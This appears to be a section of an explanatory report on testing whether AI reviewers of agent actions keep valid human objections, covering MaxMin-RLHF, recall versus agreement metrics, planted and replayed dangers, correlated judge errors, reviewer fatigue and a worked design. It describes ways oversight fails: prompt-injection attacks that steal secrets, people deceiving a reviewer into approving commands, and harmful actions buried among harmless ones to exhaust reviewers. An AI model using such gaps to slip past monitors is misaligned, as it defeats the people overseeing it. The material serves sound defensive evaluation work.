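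MaxMin-RLHF protects the group that the chatbot serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues begin by sorting raters into groups. They train several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain the reward models on their assigned raters and repeat until the groups settle. The chatbot then trains to maximise

(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(π, π₀).

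At each step, MaxMin finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour. In one test, the minority's preferred style won 60 percent of comparisons with the starting model after MaxMin training, and 45 percent after ordinary training on data with ten majority raters for each minority rater. The majority did about as well either way. But the MaxMin model seems to have been trained on equal-sized groups. With equal-sized groups, ordinary training brought the minority's result to 52 percent, so much of the apparent gain may come from the balance of the data. The test was also small, with 50 prompts, and GPT-4 served as both the raters and the evaluator.

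The method has drawbacks even when it works. It favours the worst-served group whether or not that group's objections matter, so people who dislike exclamation marks could get the same protection as the targets of an insult. It also has to compare rewards between groups, but the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores could change which group looks worst off without changing anyone's preferences, so the researchers need a further assumption to make the comparison meaningful.

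Small groups are another difficulty. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the MaxMin experiments and found that a minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before the chatbot served it nearly as well as the majority. Its method assumes that groups care about some of the same things. It learns a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, then how much weight each group gives each feature. The uncertainty in a group's rewards then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, instead of as the group grows. All else being equal, this could make the error about ten times smaller for a group that supplies 1 percent of the data.

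In a test on film reviews with a 1 percent minority, the new method raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when the researchers gave MaxMin the true preferences. In a mathematics test with a 5 percent minority, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But with minorities of 15 and 20 percent in the same test, the new method scored slightly lower than MaxMin. It could also do poorly on an objection to something no other group cares about, since the shared features might not include it.

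Any MaxMin goal also requires extra data to identify the worst-served group. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the amount needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the difference between groups, so halving the difference requires 16 times as much.

Separating the groups only during reward learning can also help. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that, in a controlled test without noisy labels, this raised accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

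None of these methods can find a minority that is missing from the labels. If an AI judge gives the majority's verdict on every joke, the labels contain no second group for MaxMin to find. Asking the judge to answer as members of different groups would add other groups to the labels, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that this moved assistants' ratings further from those of real minority groups, so the developer would be protecting a minority that the model had made up.

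## How to test whether objections survive, and how to keep them

A team that wants to replace human reviewers with an AI needs to know how many of the humans' valid objections the AI also raises. Most published tests measure how often the two agree, and an AI that never objects can score well on them.

### Agreement and recall

Suppose people object to 30 of 1,000 cases and are right every time. An AI reviewer that approves everything agrees with them on 97 percent of cases but has a recall of zero. The table compares it with two other invented reviewers.

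| AI reviewer | Objections kept | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 30 | 0 | 97.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 24 of 30 | 40 | 95.4% | 0.49 |
| Lenient | 12 of 30 | 2 | 98.0% | 0.54 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the two sides would agree if each kept its own rate of objections but objected at random. For the reviewer that approves everything, this is also 97 percent, so its kappa is zero, which shows that it is useless. But the lenient reviewer, which misses 18 of the 30 objections, still gets a higher kappa than the cautious one, which misses six. Kappa also depends on how common objections are. If half of all cases deserved an objection, the cautious reviewer's kappa would be 0.76, with the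 same recall and false alarm rate.

Accuracy can favor a judge that misses more violations. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 answers, of which 83 broke a rule. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and the second caught 57 percent, but the second had higher accuracy, 90 percent against 85, because it raised fewer false alarms. The researchers recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall (the share of violations caught) and the share of acceptable answers approved. The first judge scores higher on that measure, 0.81 against 0.75.

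With 83 violations and 917 acceptable answers, balanced accuracy implicitly treats a miss as about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not it is. A team reviewing dangerous commands should report recall and the false alarm rate separately and weigh them by how bad each kind of error is in its own work.

### Would the tests for replacing annotators detect the loss?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. Researchers set aside one annotator at a time and check, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the other annotators. They add 10 to 20 percentage points to the model's score because it is cheaper than a person. The model passes if its adjusted score at least equals the human score for half or more of the annotators.

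Suppose three careful reviewers all object to the same 3 of 100 cases, and an AI reviewer approves all 100. The AI reviewer matches the person set aside on 97 cases and does worse on 3. This 3-point gap is well within the smallest head start, so the AI reviewer passes with a recall of zero. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their datasets, 89 percent of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed.

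Their remedy is to give rare labels more weight, so that the three objections together count as much as the 97 approvals. The AI reviewer then fails, but half of the result depends on three cases. By their formula, the 100 weighted cases provide only as much information as about 12 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting by the majority label does not help preserve objections that only one reviewer raises. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority verdict, so a model could get a perfect score while dropping every lone objection. For subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, they suggest giving extra weight to cases that a single annotator flags, or to annotators from minority groups.

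The newer test by Omar and colleagues would detect the reviewer that approves everything, because it corrects for chance. In the example, replacing one of the three people's verdicts with the AI reviewer's would cut the panel's agreement from 1 to about 0.49. But if every objection came from only one person, human agreement would be near zero, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

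Running the test within each group, as they recommend, can change the result. On the DICES safety conversations, four models passed when all raters were counted together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Another version of the test also fails a model that makes the panel more uniform than people are. No version can detect an error that the model shares with the human annotators.

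### Replaying real objections

A more direct test is to collect cases in which people objected, show the AI reviewer the same material and count how often it objects too. Anthropic drew some of its 52 examples of real dangerous actions from cases like these, where people had refused, but none of the requests that Trębacz and colleagues replayed had been refused.

The main obstacle is that few teams keep the necessary records. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) write that when a person corrects an agent, developers mostly discard the correction or reuse it as training data. Even they used a written rule to imitate a supervisor, had people check the rule's verdicts, and left the use of real logs to later work.

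A useful record contains exactly what the reviewer saw, the verdict and the reason for it, which helps separate real dangers from misclicks. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that human judgments are often unreliable because researchers define their criteria vaguely or not at all, so somebody should check old objections before treating them as correct.

Replayed cases can show that an AI reviewer keeps nearly all human objections. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), people checked a Claude model's safety verdicts on 1,710 answers from AI assistants. The model flagged 79 of the 83 answers that people called unsafe in one half of the data, and 175 of 177 in the other. But people considered 31 percent of the flagged answers safe in the first half and 39 percent in the second. Unsafe answers were also common, making up roughly 10 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second. If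 only one answer in 1,000 were unsafe and the model still flagged safe and unsafe answers at the same rates, at least 98 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

A log contains only the dangers that people noticed. If nobody ever objected to a certain kind of harmful action, an AI reviewer that always approves it will get a perfect score.

### Planting known dangers

Planted cases fill part of that gap, because the team knows the right answer even if every reviewer misses it. The team can also use them to test people and AI reviewers on the same material, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regularly planting known errors in agents' work to check whether people still catch them.

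The result depends heavily on which cases the designers plant. OpenAI's Auto-review refused 99.3 percent of synthetic attacks that used hidden instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. When Trębacz and colleagues added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the figure fell to 90.2 percent. They write that the reviewer allowed these attacks mostly because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. A team can therefore change its recall by nine points by choosing different cases or changing how serious an attack must be to count. People also deceived Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and a fixed set of cases may not reveal such failures.

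Planted cases leave out problems that no designer has thought of, and they are likely to be too obvious because the designer knows what is wrong with each one. It helps to base them on real incidents and to have someone outside the team write some of them. A team should use both kinds of test, because people sometimes notice problems that designers didn't imagine, and planted cases can include ones that people miss when tired.

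### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a recall figure depends on the number of cases that deserve an objection, not on the total number of cases. If one case in 100 deserves an objection, 10,000 cases yield about 100 such cases. If the AI reviewer objects to 90 of them, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100),

or about 6 percentage points.

Even a reviewer with no misses in 60 cases may still miss one danger in 20. If its true miss rate is 5 percent, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 cases is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent.

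| What the team wants to show | Deserving cases needed | Total cases if 1 in 100 deserves an objection | Total cases if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5%, after no misses | 60 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Recall of 90%, give or take 6 points | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Miss rate below 1%, after no misses | 300 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Recall of 90%, give or take 3 points | 385 | 38,500 | 385,000 |

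A set of 100 ordinary cases, which can be enough for the alternative annotator test, would contain about one objection at the higher of these rates. Replaying and planting make larger tests practical, because the team can collect cases that deserve an objection without having someone carefully read 100,000 ordinary ones.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Three hundred rewordings of ten dangerous commands provide much less evidence than 300 different dangers. Adding judges doesn't replace adding cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five models by giving each model two prompts. The judges voted on sets of 100 answer pairs. In up to 28 percent of the sets, the result was statistically significant when the researchers treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but not when they treated each pair as one observation.

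### Asking for objections before the verdict

The easiest remedy is to have the model list possible objections before it decides, but the evidence for this is mixed. Asking for reasons first was the most useful change for reviewers of chip designs, but it usually made the average score less accurate for judges of chatbot answers. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning step by step before answering lowered models' scores in 45 percent of their comparisons. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, it led to slightly fewer passes than answering directly.

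The last two results measure agreement with people, so they don't show what happens to rare objections. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier is more relevant. Reasoning there removed about one in nine correct objections, but that stage could only remove objections. A team could instead keep the list as a separate output and send a case to a person whenever the list contains something serious, whatever the verdict. This use of the method is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

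Another option is to ask the model what share of people would object. Models estimate this better than they simulate individual people, but they tend to spread their estimates too evenly. A team can test whether the estimates are useful by comparing those for cases that drew a valid human objection with those for ordinary cases. If the two sets overlap almost completely, this method won't recover the objections.

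### Panels of models that make the same mistakes

Using several different models helps only if they overlook different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

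One way to express this is to ask how many independent judges would give as much information as the panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the answer is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. The panel did no better than its best member, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

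A panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

The strongest models may be the most likely to miss the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which each chose the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised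 its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges.

Suppose a strong reviewer misses 10 percent of dangers and a team adds a second reviewer that can also block an action. If the second is equally strong and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 6 percent of dangers will get past both. If the second misses 35 percent but the correlation is 0.07, only about 4.5 percent will, so adding the weaker reviewer catches more dangers. But if the weaker reviewer is wrong just as often about safe actions, it will also block about a third of them, so it makes more sense to let it request a closer look than to give it a veto. The correlations come from ordinary comparisons of answers, and nobody has shown that missed dangers follow the same pattern.

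An AI reviewer can also make the same errors as the model it reviews. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. A team whose agent and reviewer come from the same company should therefore test at least one reviewer from a different company.

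### Lower thresholds

Lowering the risk threshold for objecting always catches at least as many dangers, but it may also stop almost every safe action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a small Claude model score the risk of 125 agent actions. Most were deliberately difficult, such as a disguised command to delete files or a harmless one that looked alarming. The system caught every dangerous action only when it also objected to nearly 100 percent of the safe ones.

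Ordinary work contains more easy cases, so the trade-off there should be better. The labels also came from one person, and three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about the same actions. Still, the result shows that no threshold can separate a safe action from a dangerous one if the model gives both the same score. The reviewer then needs more information, such as the result of a trial run, or the case has to go to someone who knows more.

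### Passing cases to people who get tired

Sending every doubtful case to a person sounds safest, but each referral uses up attention that a later one may need. Turan simulated a reviewer who stops a share r of dangers, where

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

Here n is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger up to the 25th case, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Any action the system doesn't refer to the reviewer runs without review.

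| Cases before tiring | Safest share to refer | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, referring every action is less safe than referring about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that referred 88 percent of routine actions let such an attack through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that referred 26 percent stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

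These results assume that the reviewer tires in this way, and no real person took part. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangers even early on. The best share of cases to refer will therefore differ between teams, but the basic problem is real if attention falls quickly enough.

Data on real reviewers suggest that their vigilance does fall over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Comments on individual lines became 22 percent rarer as reviewers gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. However, the agents' code may have improved, since the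 study had no direct measure of its quality. Planting errors would help to distinguish better code from less careful review, because careful reviewers should still catch them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem *oversight saturation* and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything goes wrong. Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends choosing reviewers with the right expertise and dropping targets that reward speed. Neither work tested whether these measures preserve objections.

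### Equal risk, different benefit

If a team can refer only some cases, the obvious choice is to refer the riskiest. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, show that this can waste much of the available help. What matters is how much better the outcome would be if someone stepped in:

benefit = expected result with help − expected result without it.

An agent may be 80 percent likely to fail in two situations, but help can rescue only one of them.

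The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They repeatedly returned an agent to the same point in a task and compared letting it continue, handing over to an expert, and giving up. When the predicted chance of failure was above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent of situations and giving up was best in 48 percent. Making the predictions more accurate didn't help, because the two kinds of situation still had similar predicted chances of failure.

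They then trained a system to predict when help would improve the result. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, the system handed over to the helper 35 percent of the time instead of 48 percent, but the success rate rose from 37 to 45 percent. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. The helper was another model, so the experiment doesn't show which cases a person would improve.

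The same reasoning applies to dangerous commands. The earlier action had an 8 percent chance of harm, so approving it has an expected cost of 7.9c and blocking it 0.92c, where c is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose asking a person costs 0.1c and they approve every safe action. If they stop 60 percent of harmful actions, the expected cost of asking is 3.3c. If they stop 14 percent, about the rate of Anthropic's testers, it is 6.9c, hardly better than approving without asking. Asking is better than blocking only if the person stops at least about 90 percent of harmful actions.

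A team should therefore refer an action to a person when that person is likely to know something the AI reviewer doesn't. The owner of the old server may know about the hospital's night shift but is unlikely to spot the danger in a disguised script. For the script, the team would do better to block it or test it in a sealed environment.

### A worked design

Suppose a company's engineers approve 2,000 agent actions a week and want an AI reviewer to take over. About one action in 100 deserves an objection. All the numbers below are invented.

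For ten weeks, the engineers keep deciding on all 20,000 actions while the AI reviewer records its own verdict on each, which nobody sees. Engineers give a one-sentence reason for each objection. Two specialists then examine every action that an engineer or the AI objected to, without knowing which of them objected, and decide whether the objection was valid. They find 120 valid objections by engineers and sort them by what a reviewer needed to know to raise them.

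| What the objection depended on | Engineers' valid objections | AI reviewer also objected |
|---|---|---|
| The command itself | 70 | 67 (96%) |
| What the user wanted | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Facts missing from the record | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| All | 120 | 90 (75%) |

The overall recall of 75 percent would be misleading, because the AI reviewer is nearly as good as the engineers' own record on one kind of objection and almost useless on another. Even the 96 percent could really be as low as 88 percent.

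The specialists also read 1,000 randomly chosen actions that both sides approved. If they find nothing wrong, up to 0.3 percent of such actions could still be dangerous, or about 60 over the ten weeks. The company therefore prepares 300 dangerous cases based on past incidents at several firms. People outside the project write a third of them. The AI reviewer judges all 300. The engineers see 60, scattered through their normal work in a form that can't do any damage. Showing the engineers all 300 would more than double the rate of dangerous actions they see and probably make them more alert than usual.

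The company sets its conditions before seeing any results. For each kind of danger, the AI reviewer must stop at least as large a share of the planted cases as the engineers do, and its false alarm rate must stay below 1 percent. For irreversible actions, such as deleting backups, it must also be tested on at least 60 cases and miss none. The company checks the replayed objections separately, since an AI reviewer could do better than the engineers on planted cases and still miss the objections that only they would raise.

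Given the results in the table, the company lets the AI reviewer decide cases where the danger lies in the command itself, provided it also meets the conditions on planted cases. For objections about what the user wanted, the agent must tell the user what it plans to change and get their agreement before it starts. For objections involving missing facts, the company gives the AI reviewer a list of who uses each server, and asks the server's owner before anything is switched off. It then replays the 50 objections of these two kinds to see whether the changes recovered them.

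The AI reviewer may refer other cases to the engineers, but only ten a day at first. The company fills those ten slots with cases where an engineer is likely to know something useful, and keeps planting dangerous cases among them. It raises the limit only while the engineers keep catching the planted cases. With 60 planted cases, their measured recall could be off by about 13 percentage points, so each decision to raise the limit takes weeks of data.

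Engineers also review 20 randomly chosen actions a week without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. This sample is too small to measure recall, but it gives them a chance to raise objections nobody had planned for. Each valid objection becomes a new test case, and the company reruns the whole set whenever it changes the model, its instructions or the information it receives.
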